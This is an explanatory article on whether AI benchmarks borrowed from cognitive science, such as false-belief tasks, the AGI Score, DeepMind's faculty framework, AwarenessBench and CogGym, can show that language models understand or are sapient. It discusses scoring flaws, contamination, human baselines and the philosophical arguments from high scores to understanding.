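# Benchmarks that claim to measure sapience in AI: reasoning scores, training exposure and understanding

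## What sapience, understanding and a benchmark score are

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks test something narrow, such as school mathematics or programming. Others use tasks from psychology experiments on how children and adults reason, remember or work out what other people believe. Some readers take a high score on these tests as evidence that a system thinks, understands or has some kind of awareness. Whether they are right affects how far people should trust such systems and, on some views, how people ought to treat them.

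The Sally-Anne test is the most famous of the borrowed tasks. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because she didn't see Anne move it. Psychologists use this "false-belief task" to find out when children acquire a "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what other people are thinking. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several large language models on versions of the story. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 all earned the maximum score of 1.00, both on the basic task and on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes.

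The models may have reached the perfect score of 1.00 by working out what Sally believes, or they may have recognised a very well-known story and supplied the usual answer. In their written reasoning, models sometimes wrote that they were looking at a classic false-belief test. De Haan and colleagues concede that familiarity could explain the result on this test taken alone, but they doubt that it explains everything, since the models had also improved on quite different tasks about other people's minds. Choosing between the two explanations takes more evidence and some care with words, because "it thinks", "it understands" and "it is aware" are separate claims.

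### Sapience and sentience

In debates about AI, sapience means the capacity to reason with concepts, reflect and judge, while sentience means the capacity to have feelings and sensations. Science fiction writers tend to use the words interchangeably, but a mouse in pain is sentient whether or not it can reason. Psychologists use "sapience" to mean wisdom, roughly good judgement in the conduct of life combined with concern for other people's welfare, but people who call a language model sapient rarely mean that.

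The philosopher Robert Brandom gives the best-developed account of sapience in terms of reasons. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he holds that speakers who make a claim become responsible for it, and others may ask what entitles them to it. Understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would justify it and what it rules out. Brandom therefore separates concepts that only label from concepts that describe. A sorting machine that stamps "ripe" on red tomatoes only labels them, whereas a cook who describes a tomato as ripe also knows that it is ready to eat, will not keep for long and cannot still be hard and green.

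The answer "basket" to the Sally-Anne question could be a stamp of this sort. But other things follow from Sally's belief. She will be surprised to find the basket empty, she would go straight to the box if told about the move, and she cannot have been watching Anne. On Brandom's account, a system with the concept of belief should be able to work these points out too, and a tester can check by asking about them. In *CoMMET* (2026), a theory-of-mind benchmark for models that take pictures as well as text, most errors on one task about beliefs and desires came at the last question, which asked why a character was surprised or confused.

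In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss sentience and sapience as the two properties that people most often propose as grounds for moral status, which means counting morally in one's own right. They roughly define sapience as a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, "such as self-awareness and being a reason-responsive agent". On this view, a sentient AI system would have some moral status, as an animal does, and one that also had the sapience of a normal human adult would have the same moral status as a human being.

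Both accounts include responsiveness to reasons, but only the second emphasizes self-awareness, which affects what a test needs to measure. A logic puzzle gives evidence about whether a model responds to reasons, but almost none about whether it is aware of itself. A test of whether a model can tell what it knows from what it is guessing is more relevant to self-awareness.

Brandom treats whether a computer could be sapient without being sentient as an open question for AI research, which he describes as asking what set of abilities would in principle yield sapience. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that his theory of meaning suits language models rather well, and that one can apply it to them while staying neutral on whether they have minds. They also acknowledge serious tensions between the theory and the way the models process language.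 Even if they are right, a theory of what a model's sentences mean does not show that the model is sapient. In Brandom's account, speakers take responsibility for what they claim, and a mark for a correct answer does not show whether a model has done so.

No established benchmark measures sapience under that name. People who claim to measure it use tests of general intelligence, abstract reasoning, awareness, or metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own knowledge). *CogToM* (2026), a typical example, is a set of tests, each aimed at a different mental ability, that takes its false-belief tasks from psychological studies going back to the 1980s. Theory of mind, the ability named in its title, is at most one part of sapience. Even with a perfect score, people would have to show that the result reflects theory of mind before using it as evidence of sapience.

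Benchmark names can mislead. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) point out in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that names such as "general language understanding" and "commonsense reasoning" imply that a system needs humanlike understanding to do well, which testers ought to establish rather than assume.

### Understanding

Researchers have no agreed definition of understanding, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in their overview of the field, *Understanding Large Language Models*. Mitchell and Krakauer tie it to concepts, by which they mean internal models of things, situations and oneself that include knowledge of causes. Such models let people generalise, predict, consider what would have happened otherwise and explain themselves to others. Based on those abilities, understanding can be provisionally defined as grasping a subject well enough to explain it, apply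 it to new cases and see what follows from it. Some accounts require more, such as the right kind of internal model, and philosophers and psychologists dispute whether good performance could ever be enough.

A model can answer a question correctly without understanding it, or understand it and still answer incorrectly. One *CoMMET* task, taken from a picture booklet for testing theory of mind, concerns a father who packs a cookie. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta, answered the first question correctly. When the next question asked why the father had packed the medium cookie, the model replied that the child's mother had said to take the one in the middle. *CoMMET* classes this explanation as a complete invention, so the model apparently gave the right first answer without the understanding that should have produced it.

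De Haan and colleagues report the opposite case. In their story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had put the toys there himself. A tester who recorded only the first answer would have concluded that the model could not solve the problem. However, asking "why?" can also hint that the first answer was wrong, which weakens the evidence.

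Reasoning is a series of steps from premises to a conclusion, and the steps can be orderly even when the reasoner has a poor grasp of the situation. De Haan and colleagues gave Claude a story in which Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude listed the events in order, noted that Adu had not seen the move, called the problem a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. But the top of the chest is in plain view, so Adu would see that the flower was gone when he walked into the room. The researchers suggest that this difference from the textbook story is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene, and they attribute the mistake to Claude not picturing it rather than to a habit of copying the familiar answer. On either explanation, Claude reasoned in an orderly way without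 understanding what Adu would do.

Consciousness means having experiences, and animals are the clearest case of it occurring without understanding. A mouse can feel pain without understanding anything about its cause. It is harder to say whether understanding can occur without consciousness. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle, a word that a language model can use though it has never had the sensation. One could conclude that the model does not understand what a tickle is, or that it understands a fair amount (who laughs, where, why people cannot tickle themselves) but lacks the experience. The working definition above allows the second conclusion, in which case a test result in favour of understanding would not help settle whether the model is sentient.

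### How a language model is trained

The dispute over test scores depends on where a model's answers come from, and so on how the model is trained. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann note that one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, including psychology papers and textbooks. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. If a document contains "Sally will look in the basket", the adjustment makes "basket" more likely after "Sally will look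 in the".

Specialists have split almost evenly on whether this procedure can produce anything worth calling understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey in which 51 per cent of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Keller and Eisenmann warn against judging the question by how simple the training task is. They point out that evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

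Post-training follows. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. They then commonly use human feedback, in a procedure that Arai and Tsugawa set out in detail. People rank several answers to the same prompt. From the rankings the developers train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). For each pair of a preferred answer y₁ and a less preferred answer y₂, training reduces the quantity

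−ln σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. Finally the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward follows the raters' preferences, which track the truth of an answer only as far as the raters can judge it.

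The most recent addition is reasoning training. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics or coding, and reward it for correct answers. This teaches the model to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were trained this way. A model that takes a psychological test in 2026 has therefore been trained on text about such tests in pre-training, and has had a lot of practice producing answers that will be graded.

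### Items and scores, and the questions nobody asked

An item is one question or task in a test, with a rule for marking it. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) gives an example. Sam finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and she cannot see inside. The question is what she believes is in the bag. The correct answer is chocolate, because the label is her only source of information and she has no reason to distrust it. This reason matters as much as the answer because it shows which details of the story a capable solver has to use.

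A score summarises the marks on all the items, most often as the share of correct answers. De Haan and colleagues used a stricter scheme, giving a response two points if both the answer and the reasoning were right, one if it came close or the model corrected itself afterwards, and none if the reasoning was wrong. They then divided the average by two to get a score from 0 to 1. Each of their Sally-Anne scores rested on three stories. A model with an 80% chance of full marks on each story, independent of the others, would get all three right about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). With thirty stories, it would get a perfect score about once in 800 attempts.

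This arithmetic matters because people give tests to learn about more than the items on them. A driving examiner watches a candidate for under an hour, then licenses the candidate to drive on roads neither of them has seen. Similarly, a theory-of-mind score matters for what it suggests about situations outside the test in which one person is mistaken about something and another has to allow for it. Interpreting a score always involves an inference from the questions asked to questions that weren't. Adding items makes this inference less vulnerable to luck, but it doesn't guarantee that the items resemble the unasked questions in the respects that matter, or that the model reached its answers by a method that would work elsewhere.

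A standard precaution in machine learning against part of this problem is the held-out set, which consists of items that the test's makers keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. A model trained on the test items may score well without having learned anything more general, just as a student who has seen an exam in advance may get full marks and know only that exam. A held-out set does not help if the hidden items share a flaw with the public ones.

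Such a flaw affected an earlier test, which asked which of two statements fitted an argument. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance on it. According to Mitchell and Krakauer, researchers then found that the mere presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the correct statement. When they changed the items to remove these cues, BERT did about as well as random guessing. Its original score was accurate for those items but nearly useless for predicting how it would do on other arguments. Recent models handle altered items much better. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories using the kinds of change that had caused GPT-3 to fail, and the reasoning models they tested solved most of them, though Adu's flower was among the exceptions.

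## How tests borrowed from cognitive science are built and scored

Researchers who want to test thinking in general usually build a battery, a set of tests that each target a different mental ability. They begin with a theory of what abilities a mind has, turn it into a list of faculties, choose a task for each faculty and write the items. They then mark the answers, give the same items to people for comparison, combine the marks into an overall score and tell the public what it means. Each step involves an assumption, and later steps rarely correct an earlier mistake. For example, if the list of faculties leaves out something important, the omission will not show in the scores.

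### Choosing the faculties

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide which abilities this covers, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities based on over a century of test results. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, in which they give many people many different tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, but are no better than others at jigsaw puzzles, the two list tests probably draw on a common ability.

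Hendrycks and colleagues take ten domains from this theory, make each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and divide the points further within each domain. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind two each, and planning one. The last point is for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. The Sally-Anne task and similar tests of theory of mind therefore account for two points out of 100.

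*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework, which also has ten faculties, though they differ from the AGI Score's ten domains. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The AGI Score gives mathematics its own domain but not metacognition, and DeepMind's list does the reverse. A system that was very good at calculus but very poor at judging what it knew would therefore look better under the AGI Score, although self-knowledge is closer to what people mean by sapience.

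Both lists assume that abilities that are separate in people are also separate in machines. Factor analysis of human scores cannot establish this. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), a group of cognitive scientists and AI researchers, critique AI testing in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* and ask designers to check this assumption.

Burnell and colleagues intend DeepMind's list to cover what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. Yet they define reasoning in a way that typically excludes automatic pattern matching, which is a condition on the mechanism. A system could therefore get every reasoning item right without showing that it had reasoned in their sense.

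### From a faculty to a set of items

A task tests a faculty only if solving it takes that faculty and not much else. One theory-of-mind item in *A Definition of AGI* describes a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the question is whether she is likely to know about the mould. She isn't, because the can is opaque. But the solver has to know this about Pringles cans, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that questions of this type draw on general knowledge as well as reasoning.

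They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model that cannot store new memories may seem to remember a conversation because it can reread a very long transcript. To test storage properly, they suggest questions about earlier sessions, such as what was on yesterday's grocery list. Neither of the two models they scored earned any points for storage.

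Tools cause a similar problem. If a model can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless want to test whole systems, because those are what people use. A whole system includes the harness, the software around a model that sets its prompts, memory and tools. They accept the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, and can rise when only the tools change. At a minimum, they require that people taking the same test get the same tools.

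Burnell and colleagues set five conditions for the tasks. Each should target a specific ability, stay out of public view, pass an independent audit, vary in difficulty for people and vary in format. The second condition calls for held-out sets to guard against contamination, meaning the presence of a test's items or answers in training data. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient partly because many good ones are entirely public. They also worry about systems that have already seen "solutions or strategies" for the items. This is hard to rule out even when a designer keeps a new false-belief story secret, because psychology textbooks have long explained how to solve such stories.

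DeepMind tried to fill the gaps with a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, offered $200,000 for new tests of the five faculties with the poorest coverage: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organisers promised results for 1 June. One entrant, who describes a benchmark for executive functions in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), says the contest's premise is that it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to its training data. Candidate tests like this one still need auditing and human baselines before they can be used in the framework. The framework paper scores no real system, and its sample profiles describe hypothetical ones.

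### Marking the answers

Unlike the Sally-Anne task, questions about what a model knows of itself often have no right answer, so designers need a scoring formula, and the formula can reward something other than the ability being tested. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains several examples. Its 14,381 items cover 15 "cognitive functions", grouped into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness (knowledge of one's surroundings, including whether one is taking a test). It scores most functions by accuracy and four by other measures.

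One of the four is meta-evaluation. The model answers difficult exam questions and states how confident it is in each answer. Li and colleagues sort the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, n is the number of answers in total, and the last two terms are the group's share of correct answers and its average stated confidence. The score is 1 − ECE. A model that claims 90% confidence in ten answers and gets six right has an error of 0.30 and a score of 0.70. However, a model that gets six right and claims 60% confidence every time has no error at all. It receives a perfect score without having given any sign of knowing which six were right.

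In the "self-image" test, the model answers the same personal question ten times, such as what its favourite ice cream flavour is. The score is the sum of the squared shares of its different answers. Eight vanillas and two chocolates give 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while ten vanillas give 1. A program that always printed "vanilla" would therefore get a perfect score. The score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens. Li and colleagues ran models without reasoning training at 0.7 for this test. A lower setting would tend to make the answers more uniform, and so raise the score, without changing the model.

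The 18 models tested, the newest from 2025, had overall scores from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. All the models beat random guessing on most functions, and larger and more advanced models tended to do better.

### Comparing machines with people

A score of 66 is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same items. The human standard for the AGI Score is a description, the well-educated adult, and graders judge whether a system meets it on each task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different totals.

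DeepMind's protocol is more demanding. Evaluators first test the system on a broad suite of tasks, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and finally draw up a profile showing what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, and its members should get the same instructions and answer format as the system.

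Li and colleagues recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers, who each answered 153 items. The engineers averaged 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8 on these items and the median model 57.9. Li and colleagues write in the abstract that the best model surpasses human averages overall. It did, but it led the engineers by only 0.1 points, and one engineer scoring three points higher would have reversed that.

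The comparison is also incomplete. People did not take two of the four self-awareness tests because the researchers thought these made no sense for humans. On a third, the researchers set the human score at 100% after a pilot. The wide human lead they report in self-awareness is based on what remained.

Giving items to people can also check the answer key. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, most of which test social or moral judgement, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. The key labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A model that matched this key perfectly would appear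 to outperform people, even though most of them would disagree with its answers.

One of the nine tests came from ToMBench, which also supplied theory-of-mind items for *AwarenessBench*. Li and colleagues report that the median model beat the best human group in social awareness by 26.9%, and some of that lead could come from the answer key. The figure is uncertain anyway, because they also report that the median model beat people on only one function, which belongs to situational awareness.

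### Using human answers in place of a key

Ying and colleagues also object that an answer key with one right answer per item leaves out disagreement between people and the uncertainty of a person who is only fairly sure. They add that many theory-of-mind benchmarks consist mainly of Sally-Anne stories, although a review of the psychological literature counted 220 different tasks and measures. The stories probably appeared in the models' training data, and they are much simpler than the situations in which people ordinarily have to understand one another. Ying and colleagues recommend collecting answers from real people, comparing whole distributions of answers, recording degrees of belief, starting from a proper theory of the ability and designing richer tasks.

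Several of the critics then helped build a test along these lines, *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *COGGYM* rebuilds 258 published experiments from 100 papers on everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident or where a ball will roll. An AI agent converts each experiment into a standard format. A researcher compares the result with the original and sends it back for correction until the two match. People and models then receive closely matched instructions, pictures and response options.

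Most of the experiments have no right answer, so the model is scored on how closely its answers match people's. For each item, Wu and colleagues average the human answers and, separately, ten answers from the model. They then calculate R², the squared correlation between the two sets of averages, which is 1 when they are perfectly correlated and 0 when they are uncorrelated. But a model whose ratings were all 20 points too high would still get 1, and so would a model whose ratings were the exact reverse of people's, because squaring removes the minus sign. A second measure, which compares the full spread of answers, detects both errors.

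The researchers tested 50 models released up to April 2026. The best reached an R² of 0.59 on text experiments, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. To estimate the highest reasonable score, the researchers randomly split the human participants in half and compared the halves. After correction for the smaller groups, the results were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. They also reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, who scored 0.84 against the original answers, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noisy data and faulty conversion therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the models' shortfall.

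Wu and colleagues tested whether the models differ from people because they are better at the tasks. On the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. This is evidence against that explanation, but it comes from only 11 experiments. Wu and colleagues also checked for contamination by showing models the experimental materials and asking for the title of the source paper. Gemini named 29 of 175 titles exactly, and it did not match people significantly better on experiments whose titles it recalled more closely. This check is weak, since a model can learn an experiment's results without learning its title.

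*AwarenessBench* meets only some of the critics' demands, because it has a human sample but still marks most items against a single answer. DeepMind's protocol addresses the complaints about samples and repetitive formats. Even CogGym uses only single questions and answers, with no conversation or repeated game in which one person has to adjust to another.

The batteries also differ in what they are meant to show. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which means doing as well as people, from human-like performance, which means giving similar answers and making similar mistakes. The AGI Score and DeepMind's profiles measure human-level performance, while CogGym measures human-like performance. Neither is the same as sapience. An intelligent being from another planet might reason well but disagree with humans about who is to blame for an accident, so a poor match with human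 answers would not show that a model cannot think.

### Averaging across faculties

Adding up the AGI Score is simple. Each domain is worth at most ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
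| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The project page by Hendrycks and colleagues gives totals for only these two models, so the figures describe AI in 2025. The total more than doubled while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. With equal weights, a system that could never form a lasting memory could still score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would have a kind of amnesia and that its total could mislead.

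An invented example shows the problem more starkly. Suppose two systems take tests of five faculties, each out of 100.

| Faculty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90 | 70 |
| Memory | 0 | 75 |
| Attention | 90 | 68 |
| Planning | 90 | 74 |
| Social cognition | 90 | 73 |
| **Average** | **72** | **72** |
| **Lowest score** | **0** | **68** |

The average rates the two systems equally, although System A would forget what it was doing halfway through any long job. Averaging assumes that strength in one faculty can make up for weakness in another, which is much less reasonable when the faculties depend on one another. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, would give 0 for System A and about 72 for System B. It assumes instead that no strength elsewhere can make up for a complete failure in one faculty.

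DeepMind avoids the choice by reporting a separate result for each of ten faculties. A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty counts as having significant weaknesses, however well it does on the other nine. Averaging can still hide weaknesses within a faculty, because the simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of its tasks. A system could then score well on social cognition despite failing every task about false beliefs.

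*AwarenessBench* averages scores within each of its four groups of functions, then averages the four results. Metacognition has three functions and the other groups have four each, so each metacognitive function counts for a twelfth of the total and every other function for a sixteenth. Models with higher totals tended to do worse on two of the 15 functions: listing the facts they had used to solve a problem, and giving the same answer about themselves each time.

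### From the figure to the claim

Hendrycks and colleagues present their totals as measures of rapid progress and of the gap that remains. Ten points for reading count the same as ten points for memory, even if the memory points take far longer to achieve, so a total of 57% doesn't mean that AI has come 57% of the way to human-level intelligence. The researchers describe their weights as one of many possible choices and recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

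Li and colleagues go further and propose awareness as a "practical proxy for consciousness", partly because many researchers regard awareness as a prerequisite for it. If it is a prerequisite, a system without awareness is not conscious, but a system with awareness may not be conscious either. They also define awareness very broadly, as the capacity to represent and use information about something, which a thermostat arguably has for room temperature. They themselves advise developers to tell the public plainly that today's language models are not conscious, however aware the models may appear.

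## The argument from a high score to understanding

People who take a high score as a sign of understanding rarely state their full argument, which has three premises.

1. In people, a high score on the battery indicates certain faculties, such as reasoning or theory of mind.
2. The items demand of a model what they demand of a person, and the model has no other route to the answers.
3. Having those faculties amounts to understanding, or to sapience.

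If all three premises are true, a model with a high score probably understands. Anyone who accepts the score but rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. Psychologists can check premise 1 by testing people. Premise 2 concerns how a particular model arrives at its answers, and premise 3 is a philosophical question.

### What a high score means in people

Psychologists use the word "construct" for an unobservable property they want a test to measure, such as working memory. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A valid test should cover the important parts of the ability, and its scores should predict how people do outside the test. The scores should also correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities.

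Even well-established tests fall short of this. Intelligence tests predict schoolchildren's later grades, but only weakly, as Roitblat (2025) notes in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. Still, premise 1 is fairly well supported when researchers use an established test in its usual form. But many AI benchmarks are new, and their makers have often not done this work.

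The best evidence for that comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024, for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini did a first sift of these, and 29 experts then chose 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A reviewer answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and the claims its makers drew from it. A second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories.

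About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, even counting papers whose writers merely suggested that their design captured users' needs better. About a third compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These percentages are approximate, because when reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

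Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and judge it a generally valid measure of school mathematics. Readers go too far when they extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Readers make the same kind of mistake when they extend results on false-belief stories to social understanding in general.

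### Whether the meaning carries over to models

A test that is valid for people can be invalid for machines. Roitblat points out that an intelligence test measures how much human intelligence someone has, on the assumption that the person has some. Vocabulary is a reasonable indicator in children who grew up with the language, but it would be an absurd one in a language model, because the designers determine which words it has.

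In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks pick out separate abilities in models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If benchmarks measure separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject. One well-known test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias tests.

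Differences in model size push up all the correlations in the study. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. The correlations therefore don't establish whether models have a single general ability or separate faculties. They do mean that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence for reasoning in particular.

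### Other routes to the answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass a conversation test without thinking. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour and store them all in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are as good as its programmers could make them, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

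Nobody could build a machine that stores every possible conversation. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a conversation of 100 words would have 10¹⁰⁰ versions, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model is far too small to store them all, so it can't be holding open-ended conversations simply by looking them up. This argument doesn't apply to a published test with a fixed list of questions, because a table with a row for each of the 14,381 items in *AwarenessBench* would fit easily on a phone.

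The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the lookup-table objection in the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site. He adds that an answer can be good evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person but poor evidence when it comes from a computer. He compares this to shopping for fruit. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper knows that people have spent a long time making imitation fruit and that some of it may be on the shelf.

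A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that, before the test, a person and a model are each 50% likely to have some faculty, and that 90% of those who have it score high. If only 5% of people without the faculty score high, a high score raises the probability that the person has it to 95% (0.90 ÷ 0.95). If 60% of models without the faculty score high by other means, the same score raises the probability for the model to only 60% (0.90 ÷ 1.50).

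Roitblat puts the point more strongly, calling it a logical fallacy to infer a method from a success. One of his examples is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners are removed. One solver tries every arrangement. Another notices that each domino covers one red square and one black, whereas the missing corners were both red. Both solvers correctly answer "no" and get the same mark, but only the second can answer at once for a far bigger board.

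Roitblat is right as a matter of logic, but success can still be strong evidence when the other methods are unlikely to work. A tester can make them less likely to work, in this case by adding bigger boards. Roitblat also expects current models to fail on insight problems that nobody has solved. That looks doubtful now that even Marcus, a critic of claims about AGI, accepts in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that models have solved some open problems in mathematics.

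Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s, partly to explain why fluent speakers who know their grammar still make slips. Block's machine performs well without competence. A competent system can also perform badly, and Claude's wrong first answer about Jake's shoe box may be an example. Test design can also cause poor performance. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of benchmarks require answers in a set format, such as computer-readable code, and some models have trouble with the format itself.

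A critic who excuses slips in people but takes them as proof that models lack understanding needs to justify treating the two differently. The most developed justification is that people and models make different kinds of mistakes.

### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe an appearance of understanding without actual understanding, which they name after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. They start from the observation that people misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few questions to find the mistake.

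The formal version runs as follows. Let X be the set of all pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns each piece of text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S, drawn from X, for which

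if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets every keystone question right must therefore understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding fits those answers. Let M be the set of interpretations that language models might have. If M contains mistaken interpretations that no person would hold, a model may get every keystone question right while f still differs from f*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if M = H, meaning that models can misunderstand the concept in exactly the ways people can.

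They also make the converse claim, that human tests are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. This is too strong, because the proof needs only that every mistaken interpretation in M fail at least one keystone question. A model might misunderstand haiku in a way that no person ever has and still get one of the teacher's questions wrong. The makers of human tests chose questions that catch human mistakes, so anyone who gives those questions to a model needs evidence that they catch the model's mistakes too.

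A held-out set of exam questions can't show whether a model can use the same concepts in another kind of task. A model that gets 95% on one random sample of the exam's questions should get about 95% on another, but it may do much worse on a different kind of task.

To measure how often models can define a concept but fail to use it, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example to order, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, supplied words that didn't rhyme when asked to follow the scheme, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

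When a model had defined a concept correctly, its average failure rate was 0.40 for producing examples, 0.40 for editing them and 0.55 for judging them. The researchers doubled the error rate for judging so that guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that just over a quarter of the answers were wrong.

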